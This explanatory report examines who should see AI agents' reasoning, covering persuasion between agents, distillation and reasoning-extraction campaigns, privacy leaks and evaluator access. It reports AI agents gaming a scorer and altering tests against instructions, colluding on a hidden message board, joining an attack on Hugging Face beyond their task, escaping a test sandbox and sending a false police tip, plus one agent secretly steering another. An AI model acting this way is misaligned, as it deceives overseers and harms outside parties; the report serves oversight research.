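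In the last setting, two research agents shared a forum, files and a table of results while they worked on a problem in AI safety. One secretly aimed to steer the other towards an unproductive line of work. Persuasion made the other agent 21 percentage points more likely to change direction in this way on average, and more than 62 points more likely when both agents were Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet was also effective against other models, so the result doesn't establish that an agent is unusually open to arguments from a copy of itself, though it may be.

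The agents in these experiments were following instructions to influence each other, so the results are evidence of what they can do, not of how often they would try it unprompted.

### Do changed views change later actions?

A model may keep working the same way after it changes its stated opinion. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) looked for what they call persuasion propagation, where an argument about one subject affects how an agent behaves in an unrelated task. The agent first gave its view on a controversial claim. It then read an argument for the opposite view, read something neutral, or went straight to the task, which was to write a program or research a topic on the web. The agent saw only conversational messages, not anyone's reasoning.

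After the persuasive argument, agents spent 56 per cent longer on web research than after the neutral text, and visited 16 per cent more websites. Jeong and colleagues attribute this to persuasion, but their comparison with agents that had no prior conversation makes that doubtful:

| Before the task | Average time on web research | Average time on coding |
|---|---|---|
| No conversation | 83 seconds | 21 seconds |
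| Neutral text | 61 seconds | 51 seconds |
| Persuasive argument | 96 seconds | 25 seconds |

In both tasks, the agents that read the neutral text were the outliers, while those that read the argument behaved more like those that read nothing. The effect was broadly similar whether or not the argument had changed the agent's opinion, and agents that were easier to persuade didn't show reliably larger changes in their later work. The experiment is therefore better evidence that earlier conversation affects an agent's work than that a changed opinion does.

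A second test further supports the idea. The researchers skipped the conversation and simply stated, just before the task, that the agent believed or disbelieved a claim. Agents described as believing the claim made an average of 3.2 web searches, compared with 4.4 for those described as disbelieving it. A view in an agent's context can evidently change how thoroughly the agent works, even when the view is unrelated to the task.

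Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, asked whether one agent can make another's beliefs more extreme. Both agents ran on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. One played a character whose age, religion, politics and other traits came from a social survey respondent, and the researchers created 3,309 such characters. The other tried to radicalise the character over a 30-turn conversation. Again, the agents exchanged only messages.

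The influencing agent either strengthened a belief that mattered to the character or promoted one that didn't, such as the belief that mountains are more inspiring than beaches. Every five turns, the researchers asked the character how important the belief was, how much money and time it would give to the belief, and whether it would support violent protest or go to war. Both approaches raised the answers above those in neutral conversations, but strengthening an existing belief had the larger effect.

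Seckin and colleagues also asked about other beliefs, to test whether the model simply gave higher numbers as the conversation went on. Its answers rose for a belief related to the one under discussion and stayed low for an unrelated one, which counts against a general drift. The study shows that a small model playing a role can come to express more extreme views, such as saying it would go to war. But the model only made statements, so the study gives little indication of what an agent with real tools would do.

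### The message board in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a large group of agents influenced one another during a test that wasn't designed to study persuasion. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which an agent breaks into a program and retrieves a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. According to METR, the ones that looked for a way to cheat usually had a task that an error in the test had made impossible. Some noticed traces of other agents in Artifactory, the software that supplied them all with code packages, and found that they could leave messages there.

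An agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 started the main message board on the evening of 8 July to ask for help with an impossible task. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had taken part and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

At first, the agents mainly asked questions. Later they mostly shared ideas and findings, usually about cheating, although some worked together on legitimate solutions. Within hours, they had figured out how to generate the flag for any task without breaking into anything. METR describes this as relatively easy.

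The agents could have submitted these flags and passed. But they had concluded from the ExploitGym paper that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. METR's understanding is that OpenAI hadn't implemented this check. The agents passed the mistaken belief on to newcomers and described any agent that had seen its flag early as "poisoned". Hundreds of them then worked on ways to fool the nonexistent check. One of these projects led to the attack on Hugging Face, which was an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. Sharing information made the group more capable, but it also spread an error that no agent corrected.

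The agents also developed a hierarchy. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the founder of the board was running out of computing budget and handed its work to a successor with more resources. METR estimates that this successor sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work traceable to the successor. The group also adopted words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to manage its projects.

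The successor had no authority over the others. Most of them had the same goal, to find a way to pass an impossible test, and they may have accepted the work because it served that goal, not because they mistook the successor's messages for commands. We can't fully separate instruction from persuasion or ordinary coordination using the record of messages.

Some agents ran experiments that might make them fail their own task but would give the group information. According to METR, these experiments often helped the group reach milestones that no agent could have reached alone. Some of the agents who took part may have been sacrificing themselves, but others already considered themselves poisoned and may have thought they had little left to lose.

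By the afternoon of 11 July, most agents then using the board were taking part in the attack, and about 60 per cent of the messages and files concerned it. Agents joined even though they recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task. But METR describes one agent that read about the activity, judged it malicious and refused to take part. So reading the board didn't always lead an agent to join, although refusal seems to have been unusual among the agents that stayed on the board.

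The incident may not be typical of how other models behave. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, also took part.

The agents read one another's posts and files, but not one another's chains of thought. Only the investigators could read both. Hiding each agent's reasoning from the others would not have prevented the incident, because the message board was enough for it to happen.

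### Testing whether agents contact each other

After the incident, OpenAI began to test whether its models seek out other agents without being asked. The first results appear in the system card for GPT-6 Astra. In one test, OpenAI gave models difficult ExploitGym problems and searched their reasoning for speculation about other agents and how to contact them. It found such speculation in 43 per cent of a sample of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs and in under 4 per cent of Astra's. Astra arguably tried to make contact in 0.2 per cent of its runs.

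The drop from 43 to under 4 per cent may exaggerate the improvement, because Astra writes less of its reasoning down.

A second test avoids this problem by measuring actions. The agent has to complete a browsing task without internet access, but it can reach a simulated message board that already contains posts urging it to disclose private information, promise favours or approve illicit access. Both models found the board almost every time, as OpenAI had intended.

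| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Engaged with the board | 84% | 27% |
| Followed its improper instructions | 52% | 0% |

This is better evidence that Astra is less likely to obey instructions from unknown agents. It still used the board in more than a quarter of runs, though nobody had asked it to. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke the behaviour, so the rates don't measure how often it happens in ordinary use. Astra may also have recognised that it was being tested, especially because the scenario resembles a well-known incident.

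Both tests involve contact with strangers. In internal testing, OpenAI also noticed agents communicating with other agents working for the same user in Codex, but none of its published measurements cover this. Such communication may be harder to judge than the use of a stranger's message board, since agents that share a user often have good reasons to exchange information.

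## What can be copied from visible reasoning?

A competitor who obtains an agent's reasoning can train another model on it to copy some of the agent's ability. The reasoning may also contain private information that the agent kept out of its answer. Under some conditions, a model trained on the reasoning picks up traits of the original model that no reader could detect in the text. Showing a summary instead reduces some of these risks, but it gives legitimate readers less evidence of what the agent did.

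### How one model learns from another

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher a large set of tasks, saves the replies and discards the bad ones, such as programs that fail their tests. The student then predicts each remaining reply, one token at a time. When it gives the teacher's next token a low probability, the training algorithm adjusts the student's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make that token more likely.

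Companies often distil their own models. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists making smaller, more efficient versions of a leading model as a legitimate use of distillation. Adversarial distillation is the same process without permission from the teacher model's owner. Toner (2026) told the US Senate's judiciary committee that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic treat it as a breach of their terms of service.

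Suppose a teacher works out the shop's total for three items at £3.33 with 20 per cent tax. If the student sees only the answer, £11.99, it has to learn to produce the total in a single step, and the answer doesn't show that rounding comes last. The teacher's reasoning might read, "Three items make 9.99. Tax brings that to 11.988. Rounding once, at the end, gives 11.99." Each step is easy to learn and will be useful for other orders. If the student gets each step right 60 per cent of the time, it gets the total right about 22 per cent of the time (0.6³). If training raises each step to 90 per cent, the figure for the total rises to about 73 per cent.

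Training on a worked trace also gives the student feedback on every token, whereas checking only the answer gives it one score per attempt. In *On-Policy Distillation*, Lu (2025) calls this "dense supervision" and credits it with making training much more efficient.

### Exact reasoning compared with summaries

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, describes a test of how much the exact reasoning adds. The company trained copies of the same student model on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One copy learned from the final responses, reasoning summaries and tool interactions that users normally see, while the other had the teacher's exact reasoning. The researchers wanted to know whether harmless work could teach a student skills that are also useful in an attack.

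OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, a Spanish news report, says that after the students had imitated the teacher's text, the one with the exact reasoning usually did better than the one with the summaries. Both then had further training, which Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* identifies as reinforcement learning. After that, OKDIARIO reports, the student with the exact reasoning was ahead only when it could use the most computing power tested, and the student with the summaries did better with less.

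OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning may limit how much cyberattack ability a copier gains. That is reasonable, since a serious attacker would probably pay for the extra computing power. But the advantage was narrower than the company's emphasis on secrecy might suggest, and a copier that can do its own reinforcement learning seems to need the exact reasoning less. One possible reason for the reversal is that the student had learned to reason at length and could not finish within a smaller budget. OpenAI would have to vary the length of the traces to find out.

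Comparing two students also can't show how much either learned from the teacher. *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026), a separate study of financial reasoning, found that a model trained on its own outputs scored as well as one taught by a more advanced model. Some of the gain from distillation may therefore come from practice on a type of task, and a developer can't prevent that by hiding anything.

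### Campaigns to obtain the reasoning

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) describes an organised attempt to obtain "protected reasoning", the company's term for the chain of thought that it withholds from its models' users. The activity began in early July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. That is an average of at most about four requests per user, so few of the accounts would have stood out individually. OpenAI found related activity across more than 15,000 users and says it had stopped the campaign by 28 July.

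OpenAI attributed a core part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, but couldn't tell whether everyone involved was working together. The Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* points out that OpenAI gave no success rate and didn't say how many of the users had links to Moonshot. The figure of 16,000 requests therefore counts attempts, and outside readers can't tell how much reasoning the operators obtained.

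OpenAI says it acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for unauthorised distillation, and that the pace rose over the summer. These broader figures call for the same caution, because they depend on how hard OpenAI looks as well as on how many people try.

Anthropic made similar accusations in February 2026, when it said that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Toner notes that it was Anthropic that judged these to be distillation attempts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributes over 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot and says that Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Most of the traffic apparently targeted ordinary outputs, such as code and tool use, which summarizing the reasoning does not protect.

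The American government has since supported part of this account. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* covers a September advisory in which three US agencies named six companies and documented attempts to extract chains of thought. In July, China's commerce ministry had rejected such accusations as having no basis in fact or law, and said that American companies distil Chinese models too. Moonshot denied that it had made its Kimi K3 model by distillation.

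Independent researchers have confirmed that the reasoning could be stolen, but they have not confirmed that anyone trained a model on it. The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?* describes an August paper by researchers from the University of Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute, MATS Research and the security company Snyk. The researchers recovered hidden reasoning from models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The three companies have since fixed the weakness. The researchers also gave several open models the opening words of captured reasoning and compared how each one continued. For certain prompts, Kimi K3's text was strikingly similar to the hidden reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Two other open models, one American and one from DeepSeek, showed no such similarity to Claude.

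That comparison makes it less likely that all reasoning models sound alike. But Kimi K3 could have learned the style from text other people had posted online, and the researchers wrote that their work "cannot causally establish distillation".

### How well the new protections work

OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for their hidden reasoning and uses classifiers to screen inputs and outputs. It tested these protections with six attacking models that adapted their attempts to the system's responses.

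| Reasoning the attackers wanted | Success against GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | Success against GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

If 16,000 attempts succeeded at the rates for earlier requests, the attackers would obtain about 8,640 pieces of reasoning from the older system and 32 from the newer one. Few developers could train a useful model on 32 pieces. But both the model and the safeguards changed between the two tests, so the table can't show which caused the drop. OpenAI also ran the tests itself, and people may find approaches that its attacking models didn't.

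Anthropic also said in October that preliminary evidence showed unauthorised distillers were now getting 90 to 99 per cent less data from Claude, according to the Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk. The site also cites a researcher at a large Chinese technology company, who said that useful data once available in a single attempt might now take ten. That matches the lower end of Anthropic's range, although it is one anonymous person's impression.

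### Private information that the answer leaves out

An agent that books tables or answers customers' emails may have access to addresses, medical records and bank details. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning models keep such information out of their chains of thought. They invented 20 people, each with 26 items of personal data, and asked models whether to share a given item in eight situations. For example, a doctor may need a patient's age, but a restaurant doesn't need it to book a table. The researchers told the models to write placeholders in their reasoning instead of the real details.

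The eight reasoning models mostly ignored this. Depending on the model, between 19 and 78 per cent of the chains of thought contained at least one real item. Seven models used a placeholder in at most about 1 per cent of their chains, and DeepSeek R1 in about 5 per cent. Green and colleagues found that most leaks occurred when a question concerned a detail such as someone's age and the model wrote it down while considering whether to reveal it. When they removed such details from the reasoning afterwards, the models became less useful.

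In a smaller test, the researchers forced three models to reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175. The share of answers that protected private data rose by about 10 percentage points on average, but the share of reasoning chains containing private data rose by about 12. A company that checked only the answers would see an improvement and miss the increase in private data in the reasoning.

Hiding the reasoning from users doesn't fully solve this, because models sometimes confuse their reasoning with their answer. In one case, DeepSeek R1 correctly refused to give a user's age, then started reasoning again inside its answer and wrote that the user was 41.

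These models are now old, and a question about one particular item tends to prompt the model to repeat it. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) found the same problem when newer models handled protected records about other people. In four families of models, between 3 and 49 per cent of complete replies revealed protected information only in the reasoning. Switching on reasoning in the small model Qwen3 8B reduced the share of answers that leaked records from 55 to 42 per cent, but 65 per cent of its replies exposed records in the reasoning, the answer or both.

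Olmo 3 7B Think repeated protected records in up to 32 per cent of its replies to questions that didn't concern personal data. Most of the models reasoned in English and sometimes translated German, French or Italian records, so a filter that searched for the original wording could miss the translations. Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference for any of them.

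Those failures are consistent with the low controllability scores of models before Astra. A model with more control over its reasoning might protect customers better, but the same skill could help it hide a forbidden plan from a monitor. Researchers could test this by giving Astra both the privacy task and a monitoring task.

People who aren't meant to see the text also pose a risk. The researchers who recovered hidden reasoning in August warned that it could contain passwords and the digital keys that give software access to other services. Anyone who stores the reasoning for later checks, including a developer's safety team, keeps a second copy of any private data it contains.

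### Traits that a reader can't see

Training on another model's text can also pass on traits that have no visible connection with the text. Cloud and colleagues (2025) named this subliminal learning. In one experiment, they told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a student model, a copy of the original, on the lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards.

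In another of their experiments, the teacher wrote out its reasoning as it solved school maths problems. This teacher was a version of GPT-4.1 that the researchers had trained to write insecure code, which also made it malicious in unrelated conversations. The researchers kept only the correct solutions and had another model remove any reasoning that looked malicious. Students trained on the remaining text still sometimes gave malicious answers to ordinary questions, and some recommended murder. Students that learned from the unaltered GPT-4.1 almost never gave such answers.

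The effect depends on a shared origin. When the teacher and student came from different base models, the preference for an animal generally didn't pass between them. Cloud and colleagues also proved a mathematical result that helps to explain why. In a simplified version, a small change *d* to the base model's weights produces the teacher, and the student is the unchanged base model. On any prompt, their outputs differ by roughly *Jd*, where *J* is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. Training the student to close this gap moves its weights by a small multiple of *JᵀJd*. To see whether that takes the student towards the teacher, one multiplies the move by *d*:

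*dᵀJᵀJd* = |*Jd*|²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompt is about. If the student has a different base from the teacher, its weights play different roles and the result no longer holds. The proof covers only a small step of training, but the experiments suggest that the effect can persist through much longer training.

Reading the text isn't enough to cause subliminal learning. When Cloud and colleagues put the number lists in a model's prompt instead of training the model on them, it didn't acquire the preference. Persuasion between agents, by contrast, works through what an agent reads.

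Later work suggests the effect is fragile. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) traced most of it to a small number of tokens where teachers with different traits would have written different things. Leaving these tokens out of training mostly removed the effect, and small changes such as paraphrasing the prompts usually did too. A summary rewrites the text far more thoroughly, so it might remove most of the hidden signal. However, a summariser built on the same base model could add its own traits.

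Yu and colleagues tested a more practical case by training American models on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash to improve their financial reasoning. DeepSeek V4 Flash is heavily censored on subjects sensitive to the Chinese government. Its censorship score was 45 points higher on questions about those subjects than on matched questions about others. The American models got better at finance but were no more censored than before. The shared-origin condition would predict this result, since the teacher and students had different base models. The finding is reassuring for companies that train on a foreign model's outputs, but the researchers tested only one kind of trait, and their company, CTGT, sells models for finance.

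A company that trains a new model on the reasoning of its own older models has more reason to worry, because the old and new models may share a base model. Its staff could read every line of the training text, find nothing wrong and still pass a fault on to the new model.

### Safety and commercial interest

Developers have a commercial reason to hide reasoning, whether or not revealing it is dangerous. When OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, it gave "competitive advantage" as one reason for hiding the chain of thought, as PC Gamer's *'Please halt this activity'* reported at the time. Its other reasons were user experience and the option of monitoring the reasoning. OpenAI's 2026 posts put far more weight on safety and national security.

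Distillation is also common among the companies that might object to it. *The distillation panic*, from the newsletter Interconnects, whose author helped to build the Olmo models, describes it as standard practice in the industry. Nvidia's latest Nemotron models learned largely from Chinese open models, and the Olmo models learned from a mixture of open and closed ones. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, Musk began his reply with "Generally AI companies distill". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has defended the practice as important to open-source AI.

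A commercial motive doesn't make the safety argument false. A copied model may have the teacher's skill at finding security flaws without its refusal to attack, which is just as dangerous whether or not the teacher's owner loses money. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, adds the strategic concern that Chinese developers can use distillation to offset a shortage of computing power caused by export controls.

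The two motives would, however, justify different amounts of secrecy. The safety argument is strongest for subjects such as cybersecurity and biology, and for readers the developer doesn't know. It gives little reason to hide reasoning about a restaurant booking, or to keep reasoning from a trusted auditor. A company protecting its market would hide all reasoning from anyone who might compete. OpenAI could reply that it can't separate safe reasoning from dangerous reasoning by subject, because harmless programming work may also teach offensive skills, a possibility its experiment set out to test. That reply applies to much of what agents do, but not all of it.

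### What a summary costs the reader

O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that users pay for the reasoning and need it to trace what an agent has done. In his experience as a developer, the chain of thought often contains the first sign that an automated process is going wrong, and hiding it lets a bad process run longer. He gives no measurements. OpenAI's customers already had only summaries before November, so the new protections mainly stop people from getting around an existing restriction.

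But that restriction has a drawback, because a summary can leave out what matters most, as the shop agent's did and as GPT-5.6 Sol's sometimes did in Perrault and Wilder's experiments. A customer who relies on the summary may have to compare the agent's tool calls with the original instructions, which takes longer and can't show why the agent made an ambiguous choice.

Providers could also alter the reasoning to make it less useful for training. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) describes a way to do this by changing how the teacher model chooses its tokens. On two sets of maths problems, student models learned significantly less from the altered text than from ordinarily sampled text when the teacher was equally accurate in both cases. But the teacher's accuracy on maths doesn't establish that a person or monitor can still follow the text. According to the US agencies' advisory, some copiers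 already check whether providers have altered their models to hinder copying.

A better summary might leave out less of what someone checking the agent needs. A copier mostly wants the method, such as how the agent found a fault. Someone checking the agent needs to know which instructions it considered, what it was unsure of and whether it planned to break a rule. The shop's summary could have read, "Considered a longer repair, then changed the expected total in a test, although the instructions forbade changes to tests." A competitor would learn almost nothing about programming from that sentence, and the programmer would know to reject the edit. Developers could measure how much such summaries help copiers and checkers by training a student model on them and giving the same summaries to a monitor. The summariser would also have to leave out customers' private details and report rule-breaking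 even when the agent's reasoning made it sound like fixing a typo.

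## Who should be able to see an agent's reasoning?

After the developer, independent evaluators have the strongest claim to read an agent's raw reasoning. They can check whether the developer's monitors work and can agree to keep the text confidential. People disagree more about access for users and the public, because publishing the reasoning makes the model easier to copy and may lead companies to train models to write reasoning that looks good. Almost all current advice on this question is voluntary.

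### Five arrangements

A developer can combine several of these arrangements, for example by giving evaluators the raw reasoning and users a summary.

| Arrangement | Who can catch what | Which risk rises | Whom others must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer only | The developer's monitors can catch plans and rule-breaking that the answer leaves out | The developer may miss or play down a problem, and nobody outside can tell | The developer |
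| Developer and vetted evaluators | Evaluators can also catch weak monitors and unfounded safety claims | Trade secrets and private data may leak from more places | The evaluators to stay independent, and the developer to give them the full picture |
| Summaries for users | Users can catch departures from their instructions, if the summary mentions them | Users may feel sure of work that the summary describes badly | The developer of the summarising model |
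| Raw reasoning for users or the public | Users can catch what a summary would omit, and researchers can catch patterns that the developer missed or kept quiet | Copying, exposure of private data, and pressure to make reasoning look nice | The developer not to train on readers' reactions |
| Raw reasoning for other agents | Agents can catch one another's mistakes before passing work on | Agents may persuade one another, spread errors or coordinate | The agents' judgement, and whoever limits what they can do |

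Catching a problem takes relevant knowledge as well as access to the agent's reasoning. The developer's monitor covers a huge number of runs, so it can detect that an agent keeps altering tests. But it may lack the information to confirm that £11.99 is the right total for the shop's order, which the programmer can check in a minute. A researcher who reads reasoning from several companies' agents might notice a fault they all share.

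Giving raw reasoning to other working agents has the weakest support. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, models gave up correct answers more often when they saw another model's reasoning. A monitor reads the same text, but it doesn't have to continue the agent's work, and a developer can limit it to raising alarms. People still need to see what agents tell each other. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (2026) lists communication between agents as a separate source of evidence, alongside their reasoning, actions and internal states.

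### The Frontier Model Forum's argument

In a January 2026 brief on monitoring, the Frontier Model Forum declined to recommend that companies publish chains of thought. It wants developers to train the reasoning only to improve answers and actions. The Forum argues that if the public could read the raw text, companies would come under pressure to clean it up, and it would no longer reflect what the model was going to do. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, a 2025 newsletter post from Asimov's Addendum, lists the same concern among OpenAI's reasons for hiding its first reasoning model's chains of thought in 2024.

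The Forum would prefer developers to publish the results of monitorability evaluations, including how clear, coherent and faithful a model's reasoning is. But a company competing for a high clarity score has an incentive to make the reasoning read well, and the Forum wants to avoid that pressure. The incentive would be weaker if the test measured how many violations a monitor catches.

Publishing a model's reasoning doesn't alter its weights. If graders never see the reasoning and the developer rewards only answers and actions, the model receives no penalty when an embarrassing passage appears online.

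Readers' reactions to the reasoning could still affect training, however. Suppose two versions of the shop's agent give the same correct answer, one after reasoning full of doubts and the other after confident reasoning. Users who can see the reasoning rate the answers, and 60 per cent approve of the first version and 80 per cent of the second. If the developer trains on these ratings, it rewards confident reasoning, even though its graders never read the reasoning. The developer could prevent this by collecting ratings only from users who hadn't seen the reasoning.

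A company can also select for presentable reasoning without rewarding it during training, for example by training ten versions of a model and releasing the one whose reasoning looks least embarrassing. One choice among ten can't shape the text as finely as thousands of training steps, but a company that chose this way for every new model might gradually lose informative reasoning.

The Forum's main concern is that a company that had promised not to train on reasoning might change its mind after newspapers printed an offensive passage. This is plausible, but the Forum cites research only on the effects of training on reasoning, not on whether publication leads developers to do it. DeepSeek showed users all of R1's reasoning, and Anthropic was showing full reasoning in mid-2025, according to Asimov's Addendum. These cases don't settle whether publication has this effect, because the two companies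 differed from OpenAI in many other ways.

Publishing an agent's reasoning doesn't have to damage it, as long as the developer keeps readers' reactions out of training and out of its choice of models. Outsiders would have to trust the developer to do this, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have accidentally exposed reasoning to graders. But with public reasoning, outsiders could compare successive models and notice if the reasoning became suspiciously tidy.

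The Forum's argument is much weaker when applied to evaluators' access, because evaluators can report a problem without publishing the passages that revealed it. The Forum also acknowledges that other considerations may override its advice. For example, developers might find that process supervision, which rewards a model for good intermediate steps, makes models safer even though it makes their reasoning less informative.

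### Arguments for wider access

Programmers, lawyers and doctors act on a model's output, and a mistake can harm people with no connection to the company that made the model. A post in Asimov's Addendum therefore argues that these users, and outside auditors, need more than a "sanitized summary" of the model's reasoning. In 2025, they had no tool for checking whether a summary matched the original reasoning.

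The post doesn't ask every company to publish everything, as DeepSeek did. It proposes different levels of access:

- businesses that use AI for critical work would get the full reasoning
- safety researchers would get enough data to test their methods
- regulators of high-risk systems would get records of decisions that they can audit.

The only thing the Forum declined to do was recommend public disclosure, so the two positions are compatible on access for researchers and regulators. It is harder to decide whether business customers should have access. They have a good reason to read the reasoning, but a company that wants to copy a model can pose as a customer, as OpenAI and Anthropic say has happened. A developer could require customers to prove who they are and limit how much reasoning they can export, though this would exclude some small firms with legitimate needs.

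*Suspicious Minds* (Winter and O'Keefe, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, argues that AI systems undermine accountability if nobody can monitor them. It opens with a list of the year's incidents: OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems, a software service, in May; Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department; and Google's Gemini broke out of an outside company's test environment and hacked several companies.

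After an incident like the false tip, the agent's reasoning could help an investigator work out why it happened. A log of the message would read the same whether a user had asked for the tip, the agent had mistaken the police department for part of a test, or the agent had invented a crime to get past an obstacle. Responsibility might fall on the user in the first case and on the developer in the others. However, an agent's stated reasons can be incomplete or wrong.

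Accountability of this kind requires someone to keep the records and give them to an investigator, but it doesn't require the public to read every agent's reasoning. *The Oversight Fallacy*, by the research institute Data & Society (2026), takes this approach, recommending that organisations using agents insist on access to records relevant to an incident, independent review, and clear procedures for reporting failures.

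Keeping all the records may be impractical. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes a bank that uses agents to check new customers' identities and credit histories. Storing and processing every reasoning step, tool call and message between agents would be impractically expensive, and several companies would hold parts of the record without sharing them. Srikumar and Nguyen advise businesses to choose which details to log and to monitor high-stakes work most closely, since an agent that checks loan applications needs more attention than one that summarises meetings.

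They point to computer security, where companies may log only one packet of network traffic in 1,000. This works for spotting trends, but not for investigating a single decision. If the bank kept the reasoning from one run in 1,000, it would almost certainly have nothing to show a customer who complained about a refusal. It could instead keep all the reasoning for a few weeks, then delete it unless someone complained or a monitor raised an alarm.

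Storing agents' records for longer exposes more private data. Srikumar and Nguyen want the industry to agree on a shared format for these records, with privacy rules built in from the start. The rules would specify what a company logs, who can read it, and how long it is kept.

### Does seeing the reasoning help users?

There is little evidence on whether reading an agent's reasoning helps people judge the agent. Asimov's Addendum reports that DeepSeek's decision to show R1's reasoning was hugely popular, and that some users found the reasoning helpful for checking how the model had reached its conclusion. But a feature can be popular because it makes people feel more confident, even if it doesn't improve their judgement.

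An experiment could separate trust from judgement. Suppose users review 100 pieces of an agent's work, of which 80 are sound and 20 break a rule. The results here are invented:

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Sound work that users accept, out of 80 | 56 | 72 |
| Rule-breaking that users accept, out of 20 | 10 | 14 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 66 | 78 |

The reasoning makes these users 20 percentage points more likely to accept any piece of work, good or bad. They make more correct decisions because most of the work is good, but they are no better at telling good work from bad, and they accept four more violations. A company that reported only the total number of correct decisions would make this look like a success.

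Oxford and SaferAI researchers expect code reviewers to anchor on an agent's reasoning, which would lead them to miss more violations. UK AISI's monitor also missed more violations when it read the reasoning. But neither the prediction nor the monitor result comes from a test on people.

Companies can't easily use data from their own products to decide who should see an agent's reasoning. *Monitoring AI Systems In Production* (Gauci, 2026) summarises a report by NIST, the American standards agency, which found relatively little research on how to monitor people's interactions with AI. According to NIST, companies can't reliably infer users' intentions from usage data, and the feedback they collect is often biased or too limited.

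Data & Society recommends giving users information selected to suit the task and the person, and making it easier to connect an agent's final output with the work behind it. In the shop's case, a screen could show the altered line in the test next to the programmer's instruction not to change the tests. She could spot the violation without reading a page of reasoning or deciding whether to believe the typo excuse. Data & Society adds that people who oversee agents need time, training, authority and knowledge of the subject. Without these, even a full record may not help them much.

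### The outside evaluator's problem

An evaluator may receive an agent's full reasoning and still be unable to examine it properly. Exame reports that OpenAI temporarily asked UK AISI to process full chains of thought only with OpenAI's own models, and that UK AISI complained this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

Monitoring would be less effective because the institute couldn't use the best monitor if another company had made it, and it couldn't check whether a different family of models would catch violations that OpenAI's models missed.

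Scores are hard to compare because they depend on both the agent and the monitor. Suppose agents from two companies are equally easy to monitor. Monitor A catches 80 per cent of violations by either agent, and monitor B catches 60 per cent. If the institute has to use A for one company's agent and B for the other's, it will find a false gap of 20 percentage points between the agents. It could correct for this only by running both monitors on the same records, which the restriction ruled out unless both monitors came from OpenAI.

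OpenAI may have wanted to keep its models' reasoning off competitors' servers. That would be a legitimate concern, but the institute could address it in other ways, such as running an open model on its own computers so that no other company received the text. An open model might be a weaker monitor than the best commercial ones, but the institute could use it on every company's agents.

In November 2026, OpenAI began giving some evaluators much wider access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi describes its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, the evaluators can examine unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the staff responsible. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. One claim they will test is that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an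 attempt to subvert its safeguards.

The agreement also limits what Apollo can publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. Readers will learn that some evidence is missing, but they may not be able to judge how much it matters.

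Zvi welcomes the agreements and thinks OpenAI chose good evaluators, but he argues that the agreements fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees.

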